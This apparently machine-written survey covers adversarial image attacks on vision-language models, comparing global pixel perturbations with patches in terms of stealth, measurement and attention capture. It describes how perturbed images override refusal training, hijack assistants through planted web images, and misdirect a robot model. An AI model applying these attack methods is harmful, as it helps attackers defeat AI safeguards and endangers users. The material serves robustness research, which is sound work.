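# Global and patch perturbations in image attacks on vision-language models: the trade-off between stealth and effect

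## What are global and patch perturbations?

An adversarial image is an image that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong or unwanted output. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text together and produce text, are vulnerable to such images, and so are products built on them, from chat assistants to robots. Attackers alter the image in two main ways. A global perturbation changes nearly every pixel by a very small amount. A patch changes only a limited region, but the attacker can set the pixels there to any value. Global perturbations look like faint film grain, when people notice them at all, while patches tend to look like garishly patterned stickers.

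### From pixels to text

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and each number usually runs from 0 to 255. An image of 224 × 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Most VLMs use a vision encoder and a connector to convert the image into vectors that the language model can process.

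The encoder cuts the image into small square cells and turns each cell into a vector, called an image token. In the experiments of Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a 224 × 224 image splits into cells of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 16 × 16 and so 256 image tokens. The connector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two dominant designs for it: a simple projection, which keeps every token, and a resampler, which compresses the grid into a fixed number of tokens (64 in Flamingo, an early VLM). Finally, the language model takes the image tokens together with the user's prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. In symbols, with x for the image and t for the prompt:

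answer = LanguageModel( Connector( Encoder(x) ), t )

Current models often merge cells to save computation. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 cells and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of cells into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains, and *VTCBench* (2025) reports 784 tokens for an image of the same size. One token covers 56 × 56 pixels in Gemma 3 and 32 × 32 in Qwen3-VL. A 56 × 56 patch that lined up with the grid would fill exactly one of Gemma 3's 256 tokens, while a global perturbation reaches all of them.

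Some models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, have no connector and never write text. They pass images and captions through two separate encoders and compare the resulting vectors to score how well an image and a caption match. *NeoMME* (2026) contrasts these models, which are used mainly for retrieval, with VLMs that generate text. Attackers can target CLIP directly, for example to make an image match the wrong caption. Many VLMs also use CLIP's image encoder, and *MS-Resampler* (2026) lists CLIP among the standard visual backbones of later models. An attacker who downloads CLIP may therefore already have part of the target model.

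Attackers will have fewer model parts to copy if more developers stop reusing public encoders. Some developers now train the encoder from scratch along with the language model, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, and others drop the encoder and feed the cells straight into the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues found that, with the same total computation, an encoder trained jointly from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, but models without an encoder did worse on visual questions.

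### The two formulas

Let x be the original image, written as a long list of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x′ be the altered image. A global perturbation has the form

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and i is the position of an entry in that list. The budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any value may change. Since ordinary image files store 256 levels for each value, researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value go up or down by at most eight levels. The attacker must also keep x′ within the valid range and round it to whole levels, because an 8-bit file can't store anything finer.

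A patch has the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m is a grid of the same size as the image, with 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and p holds the attacker's pixel values. The formula keeps the original pixel where m is 0 and replaces it with the value from p where m is 1. It has no ε, so the area of the mask limits the attacker instead.

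A grey 4 × 4-pixel image with values on the 0–255 scale illustrates both kinds of perturbation. The global perturbation has a budget of 8/255. The patch mask covers the four pixels at the bottom right.

```
original x           global, x + δ        patch, (1−m)⊙x + m⊙p

120 122 125 130      128 114 133 138      120 122 125 130
118 121 126 131      110 129 134 123      118 121 126 131
115 119 124 129      123 127 116 137      115 119 255   0
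112 116 122 128      104 108 130 120      112 116   0 255
```

The global version changes all sixteen values by 8 levels each, for a total of 128 levels. The patch changes only four of the values, by between 122 and 131 levels each, for a total of 509. The patch is therefore the smaller change by number of altered pixels, but the bigger one by largest or total change. Measures of image quality, discussed later, have the same ambiguity.

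Setting δ = m ⊙ (p − x) lets us write the patch formula as x + δ, the same form as the global one. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this single expression for both. A global δ has many small entries, while a patch δ has a few large entries and is zero elsewhere. In one mixed form, the attacker keeps the pattern p within some ε of a harmless picture so that the patch passes for an ordinary sticker.

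### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the output the attacker chose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, express both using a function L that measures the distance between two outputs. An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes L(new output, original output), and a targeted attacker looks for the δ that minimizes L(new output, chosen output).

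Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack changes only the sign and reference point of the objective, but it can make the attack much harder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, perturbed 1,000 photographs with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and asked four open VLMs to describe them. A separate language model judged the descriptions. In the untargeted attack, at least 93% of each VLM's descriptions no longer fitted the original photograph. In the targeted attack, each photograph had to pass for another one picked at random, and success ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision.

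Both of those figures are "attack success rates", but the term can mean different things. *VisInject* (2026) criticises some earlier benchmarks for counting an attack as successful whenever the answer differs from the normal one, even if the attacker's chosen text never appears. Criteria for targeted success also vary. Zini and colleagues accepted any description with the right meaning, whereas other researchers require the attacker's exact sentence.

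A perturbation may also be universal, meaning that it works on many inputs. For image classifiers, this meant many different images. For VLMs, it can also mean many different prompts, since the attacker seldom knows what the user will ask and so wants one image that keeps its effect whatever the prompt. Both global and patch perturbations can be universal in either sense, with targeted or untargeted goals.

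### What the attacker knows

The attacker's access to the model decides how he can search for δ or p.

| Access | What the attacker has | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights of the whole model | Computes gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, and follows them |
| Encoder-only (grey-box) | The weights of the vision encoder | Follows gradients through the encoder alone and so controls the image tokens |
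| Transfer | Other models, called surrogates | Makes the perturbation on the surrogates, then tries it on the target |
| Score query | The target's answers with confidence scores | Tries many changes and keeps those that move the scores |
| Hard-label query | The target's final output only | Tries many changes with only the output as a guide |

Attacking only the encoder takes less compute than attacking the whole model. In the four VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, and the attack did not need gradients through the rest. Attackers can also combine levels of access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) first made perturbations on surrogates such as CLIP, then refined them by querying the target, which returned only text.

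Papers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box inconsistently. Ai and colleagues call an attack through the encoder grey-box, while Zini and colleagues call it white-box. Zhang and colleagues classify query attacks as grey-box and reserve black-box for transfer attacks, while Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, call both black-box. It is safer to check what the attacker had access to than to rely on the label.

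### From classifiers to VLMs

Both kinds of perturbation are older than VLMs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and found changes too small to see that switched the label to one they had chosen. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and in one set AlexNet labelled every image an ostrich, whatever its subject. They also found that other networks misclassified many of these images, even networks trained on different data. Transfer attacks still depend on this.

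In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the global perturbation its standard form, in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. They changed a classifier's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They argued that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change in it.

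For the next few years most researchers assumed that an attack should be hard to see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that requirement in *Adversarial Patch*. Their attack worked by "completely replacing a part of the image" with a pattern optimised over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in any scene. When they placed a printed sticker beside a banana on a table, a classifier went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". They argued that a visible attack is practical because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a person who notices the sticker may take it for art. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), another group developed a similar attack for digital images, called LaVAN, at the same time, and a later method produced patches without access to the classifier's internals.

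After attacking older captioning and question-answering systems, researchers turned in 2023 to VLMs built on large language models. Zhao and colleagues used global perturbations to make several open VLMs describe things that were not in the picture. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested VLMs trained to refuse harmful output. With white-box access and no effective limit on ε, they overcame that training in 100% of attempts. The best text-based attacks at the time did far worse on comparable language models. Carlini and colleagues attributed the difference to the input, since an attacker can adjust nearly continuous pixel values little by little but has to replace whole words.

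Patch attacks on VLMs appeared the same year. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) attacked one VLM, LLaVA, with global perturbations under an ε limit, patches in a fixed position and patches in random positions. Ai and colleagues (2026) overlooked this work when they wrote that nobody had yet investigated patch attacks on large VLMs.

### The trade-off as a question

The assumed trade-off between stealth and effect rests on two separate claims, neither of which is obviously true. The first is that a faint change to an image is hard to see but has a weak effect, and the second is that a patch has a strong effect but is easy to notice.

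One claim is that fainter perturbations succeed less often. The experiments of Zini and colleagues support it only in part. When they raised the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.20, which is far from faint, targeted success rose from 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL but stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Untargeted success was already so high at 0.05 that a larger budget could add little. How much faintness reduces success seems to depend on the model and, even more, on whether the attack is targeted.

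The other claim is that confining a perturbation to one region makes it easier to notice. Ai and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a patch leaves most of the picture clean while global noise disturbs all of it, and that an attacker with only hard-label access needs stronger, more visible noise. Their argument is somewhat convincing for hard-label access, but much less so when gradients are available and changing each pixel by a few levels is enough. Viewers may also be quick to notice the one odd square in an otherwise clean photograph.

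The importance of stealth also depends on the situation. Carlini and colleagues point out that a user who attacks a chatbot directly doesn't need to hide anything, whereas an outsider who plants an image for someone else's assistant to process may face stricter limits. Bailey and colleagues match each type of perturbation to a situation. An attacker who must trick a person into passing on an image needs it to look harmless, which favours a small ε. An attacker who controls one picture on a web page, and hopes that an assistant will process a screenshot of the page, has to use a patch, even a visible one, because he cannot change the remaining pixels.

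A fair test of the trade-off must therefore compare global and patch perturbations on the same model, with the same attacker access, goal and criterion for success, and use a measure of visibility that does not inherently favor either type.

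## How is stealth measured, and what do the measures miss?

No measure in common use treats global and patch perturbations evenly. An attacker can limit three things: how much each pixel value changes, how much of the image changes, and how odd the result looks. A global perturbation limits the size of the changes and a patch limits their area, so the choice of measure can determine which one rates as stealthier. Neither limit controls how odd the image looks. Faint noise can show up as grain on a clear sky, and a large sticker on a lamp post may look ordinary.

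### Six common measures

Three measures depend only on the list of changes δ. With n for the number of values in the image, and every value on a scale from 0 to 1, they are:

```
largest change  =  max |δᵢ|
ℓ2 distance     =  √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ² )
PSNR            =  10 · log₁₀( n / (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) )
```

The ε budget caps only the largest change, not the number of values that change or the pattern they form. The ℓ2 distance combines all the changes into one total, giving large changes extra weight by squaring them. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the same total in decibels (dB), with higher values for closer images. For images of the same size, PSNR and ℓ2 distance always give the same ranking, so reporting both adds no information.

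None of the three depends on where in the image the changes are. If an attacker moved the same changes from a leafy hedge to a smooth forehead, the scores would stay the same, although people would notice the changes much sooner. The measures can also exaggerate harmless changes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly see a slight rotation or shift of a picture, yet it produces a large distance because nearly every pixel gets a new value.

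SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images one small window at a time. For a window a in the original and the matching window b in the altered image,

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The overall score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Noise lowers the score more in a smooth window than in a textured one, which fits human vision fairly well. However, because the score is an average, a large unchanged background can offset a ruined region.

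LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity, passes two images through a trained image network and compares the activations. Its designers fitted the weights to human judgements, and a lower score means a closer match. Adversarial noise is made to disturb networks of this sort, so a network-based score may overstate how visible the noise is. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found this effect with a simpler distance, taken from the last hidden layer of a classifier. Viewers strengthened a perturbation until they could just notice it. On a photograph of a macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for just-noticeable adversarial noise and 1.8 for equally noticeable random dots.

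BRISQUE needs no original image. It checks whether the contrasts between neighbouring pixels follow the statistics of natural photographs, then predicts a quality rating, where lower is better, using a model trained on people's scores for distorted pictures. It responds to blur, noise and compression but does not assess whether objects belong in a scene, so a sharp photographic sticker in an absurd place can still score well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies a related measure, NIQE, to natural-looking patches in attacks on robots, but scores only a crop around the patch, which can completely change the result.

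### A worked example

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. If a global perturbation moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, the squared changes add up to about 148. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of that sum, about 12.2, and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(150,528 / 148), about 30.1 dB.

Suppose a 60 × 60 patch replaces part of the same image and changes the values there by a root-mean-square of 0.3 (about 77 of the 255 levels). The patch contains 10,800 values, so the squared changes add up to 10,800 × 0.09 = 972. That gives an ℓ2 distance of 31.2 and a PSNR of 21.9 dB.

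| | Global, 8/255 | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 7.2% |
| Largest change | 0.031 | at least 0.3 |
| Mean absolute change, whole image | 0.031 | at most 0.022 |
| ℓ2 distance | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| PSNR, whole image | 30.1 dB | 21.9 dB |
| PSNR, 60 × 60 region only | 30.1 dB | 10.5 dB |

The patch changes the image more than the global noise does by ℓ2 distance and PSNR, but less by mean change, and it leaves 93% of the image untouched. To match the PSNR of the global noise, the attacker would have to shrink the patch to about 23 × 23 pixels or cut the change inside it to about 30 levels. Even at equal PSNR, few people would call a 30-level square as discreet as 8-level noise.

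PSNR also depends on the size of the image around the patch. Putting the same 60 × 60 patch, with the same strength of change, into a 448 × 448 image raises the PSNR by 6 dB to 27.9 dB, because the unchanged area is larger. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), which studies hard-to-see patches for image classifiers, avoids this dilution by scoring only the altered region. In its tests, a conventional patch that covered 14% of the picture had an SSIM of about 0.01 within its own region. Averaged with a perfect score for the rest of the picture, that would still come to about 0.86. Readers comparing patch papers should therefore first check which area the scores cover.

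### Standard attacks inside a mask

The simplest way to isolate the effect of area is to restrict a global attack to part of the image. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) restricted three standard white-box attacks with a central mask, which they shrank in three steps. FGSM changes every permitted value once, by the full ε. PGD takes many small steps and stays within ε. C&W searches for a wrong output while penalising the ℓ2 distance from the original image. The target was InceptionV3, an image classifier rather than a VLM, tested on 50 pictures from nine classes. FGSM counted as successful if it halved the classifier's confidence, and the others if they caused a misclassification within 250 iterations.

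Reddy and Gujral describe the masks as 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels, but their FGSM results suggest that these are shares of the image's width and height. FGSM changes every pixel value inside the mask by the same amount, so the mean change should be proportional to the mask's area. It fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which fits masks covering 56%, 25% and 6% of the image. The smallest mask would then cover about the same share of the image as the patch in the worked example.

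| Attack | Success, whole image | Success, smallest mask | Mean change | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76% | 22% | −94% | one step |
| PGD | 100% | 36% | −70% | about 24 times as many |
| C&W | 82% | 72% | −60% | about 7 times as many |

Confining the attacks to a mask made all of them less successful at the smallest mask size, and PGD and C&W needed much more computation. C&W's success rate was affected least, and it rose slightly at the largest mask, though only by three images out of 50. The attacks also made larger changes to the pixels they could still alter. If the smallest mask really covers 6% of the image, the average change inside it was about five times as large as in the global attack for PGD, and six times for C&W.

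Reddy and Gujral's evidence that local noise gives better image quality is weaker than their abstract suggests, and it includes no judgments from human viewers. They report higher PSNR for local noise, but their table shows changes of less than a ten-thousandth of one percent, and most of the PGD and C&W values fall slightly. These values are very unlikely to be ordinary PSNR, because limiting FGSM noise of unchanged strength to a sixteenth of the area would raise PSNR by about 12 dB under the usual formula. SSIM improved by up to 9% for FGSM but barely changed for PGD and C&W. The only clear improvement is a lower mean change, and much of that follows directly from the smaller area.

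### A thin X across the picture

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacks VLMs and changes a much smaller area. It alters only the pixels on two crossing diagonal lines, which number 1,532, or 1.04% of a 384 × 384 image. Each value may move by up to 0.25, about 64 levels. XSPA thus combines a small mask, like a patch, with a cap on each change, like a global perturbation, though the cap is loose. The attacker computes the values with gradients through a CLIP-type surrogate, and extra terms in the objective penalize large changes and abrupt steps along the lines.

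On 300 photographs, the X cut the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, from 97% to 30%, and that of OpenAI's CLIP from 93% to 41%. Hu and colleagues then applied the perturbation, unchanged, to six older VLMs. With GPT-4 judging the answers to questions about the image, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 68% to 47%, and that of one version of BLIP-2 fell from 63% to 19%. Steering a VLM towards a chosen output was much harder. In a separate test on 214 suitable images, BLIP-2 never mentioned the attacker's chosen object in its caption.

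The X scores well on the usual measures of stealth, with a PSNR of 34.2 dB, an SSIM of 0.973 and an LPIPS of 0.065. Its PSNR is 4 dB better than that of the 8/255 noise in the worked example. But the reported averages imply that the changed values, which all lie along two straight lines, moved by about 44 levels. GPT-4o rated how natural the images looked on a four-point scale, and gave the clean photographs 3.65 and the attacked ones between 2.7 and 2.9.

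Hu and colleagues also ran a control with the same number of pixels and the same cap, but let the attack use the 1,532 most sensitive pixels of each image, wherever these lay. It reached its target class on the surrogate in 94% of attempts, against 83% for the X. The freely chosen pixels were the less visible change by PSNR (34.6 dB), while the X was less visible by SSIM and LPIPS. So even with equal area and cap, which perturbation counts as stealthier depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues call XSPA "imperceptible" in their title, but in the appendix they decline to infer this from the attack's success, and they report no human ratings.

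### What people notice

Viewers miss much of the noise that works on current VLMs, even when they are looking for it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, a global transfer attack. Viewers saw 50 images, half of them perturbed, and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. At a budget of 16/255, they caught 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they caught 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. Targeted success on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also lower with the fainter noise, at 44% compared with 68% at 16/255.

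The budget alone does not determine what people see. In a second test, ten viewers looked at 40 images made by four attacks, all at 16/255. They picked out 84% of the AnyAttack images as perturbed, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told the viewers that exactly half were and had them choose 20. This fixes the average at 50%, so the percentages are not ordinary detection rates. The order is still informative, and it conflicts with ℓ2 distance, which was slightly larger for SSA-CWA than for AnyAttack.

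At smaller budgets, whether people notice a perturbation depends heavily on the task, and an inspector who has the original is much harder to fool than one who sees a single image. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used photographs of faces, viewers did no better than chance at 4/255. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, viewers could switch between the original and the altered picture, and they typically noticed FGSM noise on a photograph of a panda at about 4 levels per value.

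Confining a change to one region can make it easier or harder to notice. Sen and colleagues analysed the answers of 42 attentive viewers, who judged ten kinds of change on three photographs. Viewers generally noticed wider changes at lower strengths, but the panda photograph was an exception. They noticed a shift in a central square, covering 11% of the picture, at a median of 6 levels, but an equal shift of the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white fur made the square's edges stand out. Location also mattered. On a photograph of a cat, viewers noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 levels, but noticed the same number of changes at random positions only at 62.

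Attackers can make noise harder to notice by confining it to visually complex parts of an image. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) compared this confined noise with ordinary whole-image noise. Both versions made a classifier at least 99% certain of a wrong label. Thirty-five viewers saw each altered image next to the original for five seconds and said whether the two were identical. They answered "identical" far more often for the confined noise.

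Dutta and Zhang extended the idea to a square patch. Their method places the patch where the classifier is sensitive and the texture can hide changes, and it shifts the three colour channels together to preserve the underlying colour. Twenty-eight viewers, all with a machine-learning background, compared attacked images with clean ones. They spotted 94.5% of the patches made with ordinary noise of up to 16/255, but only 4.2% of the new ones. A patch covering 14% of the picture can therefore go unnoticed, at least in a white-box attack on a classifier. Comparing the 94.5% with the 42% for M-Attack-V2 does not prove that patches are easier to see, because only Dutta and Zhang also showed their viewers clean images.

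The automatic scores would not have predicted such a wide gap. On everyday photographs, LPIPS within the patch region ranged across classifiers from 0.06 to 0.23 for Dutta and Zhang's patches and from 0.19 to 0.32 for the noise patches. Dutta and Zhang's patches scored better on every classifier, but the two ranges overlap.

Larger comparisons of scores with human judgement have produced conflicting results. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and people's ability to detect adversarial images, and LPIPS did better than ℓ2 distance. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 346 people for six attacks that recolour or partly regenerate a photograph. They tested 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and none reliably tracked the ratings. Even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3. The disagreement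 is probably due in part to what each study compared. The 2020 study covered several types of attack at three strengths each, which produced differences large enough for a score to detect. *SCOOTER* compared individual images made by the same attack, where the differences are subtler. LPIPS may therefore separate crude attacks from subtle ones but be poor at comparing two subtle images.

Sen and colleagues also found no measure that fitted their data. They tried SSIM, the network distance, and ℓ2 distance, including versions with other powers in place of the square. The best approximation came from cubing the changes instead of squaring them, which gives large changes more weight. By that measure, the patch in the worked example would be at least about four times as large as the global noise, compared with two and a half times by ℓ2 distance.

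A VLM is not a dependable substitute for human viewers either. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rating task. It flagged about 90% of the images from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from the attack that people also found hardest to spot. The naturalness ratings for XSPA came from the same model, so they warrant caution.

### Visible or suspicious?

Viewers in these experiments knew that some images might be altered and were looking for changes. People scrolling past a picture online have no such warning, so the detection rates probably overstate how often they would notice faint noise in everyday use.

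People can usually see an ordinary patch, so the attacker cares more about whether anyone reacts to it. People see stickers, logos and advertisements all day and ignore them, so an attacker may gain more from a believable design than from a smaller or fainter one. This is why some patches are designed to look natural. PSNR doesn't measure believability, so a believable sticker and a garish one get the same score if their squared changes add up to the same total. BRISQUE and NIQE give better scores to natural texture, but they don't measure whether a sticker makes sense where it is.

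A visible patch can show an attentive viewer both that someone has tampered with the image and which wrong label the attacker wants. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 87% of people shown photographs with small patches made by LaVAN identified the classifier's wrong label more often than chance. Some of the patches looked like miniature versions of the target object.

There appears to be no study in which human viewers compare global perturbations with patches that are equally effective against the same VLM. Ai and colleagues claim that patches disturb a picture less than global noise, but this claim therefore remains untested on people, and their discussion of perceptibility cites no evidence from viewers.

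## How does each perturbation change what the model computes?

In a linear model, we can calculate how large a patch must be to shift the output as much as a global perturbation with a given budget. This calculation does not closely match the behavior of vision transformers, which divide an image into cells and encode them as tokens, partly because a single token can gain far more influence than its share of the image.

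### A linear score

Suppose a model computes one score from the image, for example how strongly it favours a wrong answer, as a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ changes this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, an attacker with budget ε gains most by moving every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative:

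global gain = ε · (sum of |wᵢ| over the whole image)

In a patch, only the valid range from 0 to 1 limits how far a value can move. A value of 0.8 can rise by only 0.2, though it can fall by 0.8. If the attacker needs to go up as often as down, whatever the original values, the average usable change, r, is 0.5. The patch then gives

patch gain = r · (sum of |wᵢ| inside the patch)

When all the weights are the same size, each sum is proportional to the area it covers, so the two gains are equal when the patch covers a fraction ε/r of the image. For ε = 4/255 and r = 0.5, this fraction is about 3%.

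| Global budget | Break-even area | Square patch in a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3.1% | 40 × 40 pixels |
| 8/255 | 6.3% | 56 × 56 pixels |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 79 × 79 pixels |

These figures are only illustrative. Real weights are unequal, which helps a patch attacker who can choose the location. If the weights in some region are five times the average, the break-even area for ε = 4/255 falls to 0.6%. The weights also change as the image changes, so a gradient computed on the original image may be inaccurate once a patch has greatly changed the pixel values.

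Even a small perturbation can move an image into a region where a piecewise-linear classifier computes a different linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested such classifiers and found more boundaries between linear regions in the direction of an FGSM attack than in random directions. The paper concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The result rules out exact linearity, but a linear estimate can still give the attacker a useful direction, and FGSM needs only one such estimate.

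*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows a more direct check of the arithmetic. It attacked DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that classifies images, by changing between one and four of its 196 cells under various caps on each pixel's change. Attacks on four cells at a quarter of the cap did much more damage than attacks on one cell at the full cap, whereas in a linear model with equal weights the two would do the same damage. One cell with a cap of 32/255 left DeiT-S with 46% accuracy, while four cells at 8/255 left it with 28%. With caps of 128/255 and 32/255, accuracy was 15% and 0.6%. Pixels that reach 0 or 1 explain part of the second gap, but little of the first. Making a change stronger within one cell therefore seems to bring diminishing returns.

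Fu and colleagues also fixed the number of altered pixels at 0.5% of the image, with no cap on how much each pixel could change, and varied how many cells the attack could spread them over. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without attention, kept 24% accuracy when all the altered pixels were in one cell but only 0.2% when they could be anywhere. DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 8% and 4%. Confining the changes to one cell therefore weakened the attack much more against ResNet-50 than against DeiT-S.

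### Two routes through attention

Attention is the step in which each token collects information from the others. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The match between token i's query and token j's key gives a score zᵢⱼ, and these scores determine the attention weights αᵢⱼ:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights for each token i add up to 1, and its output is the weighted average of all the values. If primes mark the quantities for the attacked image, the output changes by

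Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ) + Σⱼ (α′ᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼ) v′ⱼ

The first sum is the effect of altered content, and the second is the effect of redirected attention. A global perturbation moves every token slightly, and these movements can add up in the first sum much as they do in a linear score. A patch that fills one of 256 cells moves one token a long way, but if attention is evenly spread, the first sum multiplies that movement by only 1/256. The patch can affect the rest of the image much more if it also attracts attention.

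Attention weights depend exponentially on match scores, so a patch can dominate attention by raising the score of a single token. If 256 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.4%. Raising one token's score by 5 increases its weight to 37%, and raising it by 8 increases it to 92%. At 92%, the other tokens take most of their new content from the patch's token and carry its influence into the next layer.

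### How a patch captures attention

One patch can draw attention from nearly every token at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Give Me Your Attention* by the positions of the queries and keys. When the queries form one cluster and the keys another, a key that moves towards the queries becomes the best match for most of them. They found that trained vision transformers have features that favour this, including large weights that amplify a change in one token.

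Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this route. In the models Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards high match scores directly, before the exponential. They placed a 16 × 16 pixel patch, which filled exactly one cell, in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs.

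| Classifier | Patch area | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ordinary patch | Accuracy, with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger input | 0.17% | 86% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 81% | 49.0% | not applicable |

The ordinary patch already caused most of the damage, so these results alone do not prove that redirected attention is the main cause. An experiment on DETR, an object detector, gives stronger evidence. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so they measured its effect on objects elsewhere. On one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the standard detection score from 54 to 2 when the attacker optimised only the attention in the first layer, compared with 32 for the ordinary objective. On another version, the attention-only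 attack was only slightly more effective, cutting the score to 30 compared with 35 for the ordinary one.

Whether attention moves towards a damaged region depends on the type of damage. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same settings, then damaged individual cells of the images. When they applied natural corruptions to 96 of the 196 cells, DeiT-small misclassified 7% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18%. When they put an adversarial patch in a single cell, DeiT-small misclassified 62% and ResNet-50 misclassified 31%. Attention maps showed that DeiT's attention largely avoided the corrupted cells but moved towards the adversarial one.

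Gu and colleagues supported this explanation by changing the attention. Smoothing the attention weights so that no single token could dominate made the transformers more resistant. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, and Mixer, which cuts images into cells but has no attention, were both about as resistant as convolutional networks.

How well the patch lines up with a cell also matters. A patch made for one cell of DeiT-tiny fooled it on 63% of images. The same patch still worked on 28–29% when moved 16 pixels onto a neighbouring cell, but on less than 3% when moved by a single pixel. An attacker can avoid much of this loss by optimising the patch for its actual position. Patches placed at random, without regard to the grid, still fooled DeiT-small on 48% of images. The patch's strength matters too. A one-cell patch with a cap of about 8 levels fooled DeiT-tiny on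 only 11% of images.

These experiments used classifiers and detectors from before 2023, but researchers have since seen attention capture in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM that outputs robot actions. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a 50 × 50 adversarial patch, about 5% of the picture, in the camera view of OpenVLA. The words of the instruction attended to the robot arm and the relevant objects in clean images, but mainly to the patch when it was present, in both the first and the last layer. The attack objective rewarded only changes in the image tokens and in how well they matched the instruction, with no term for attention.

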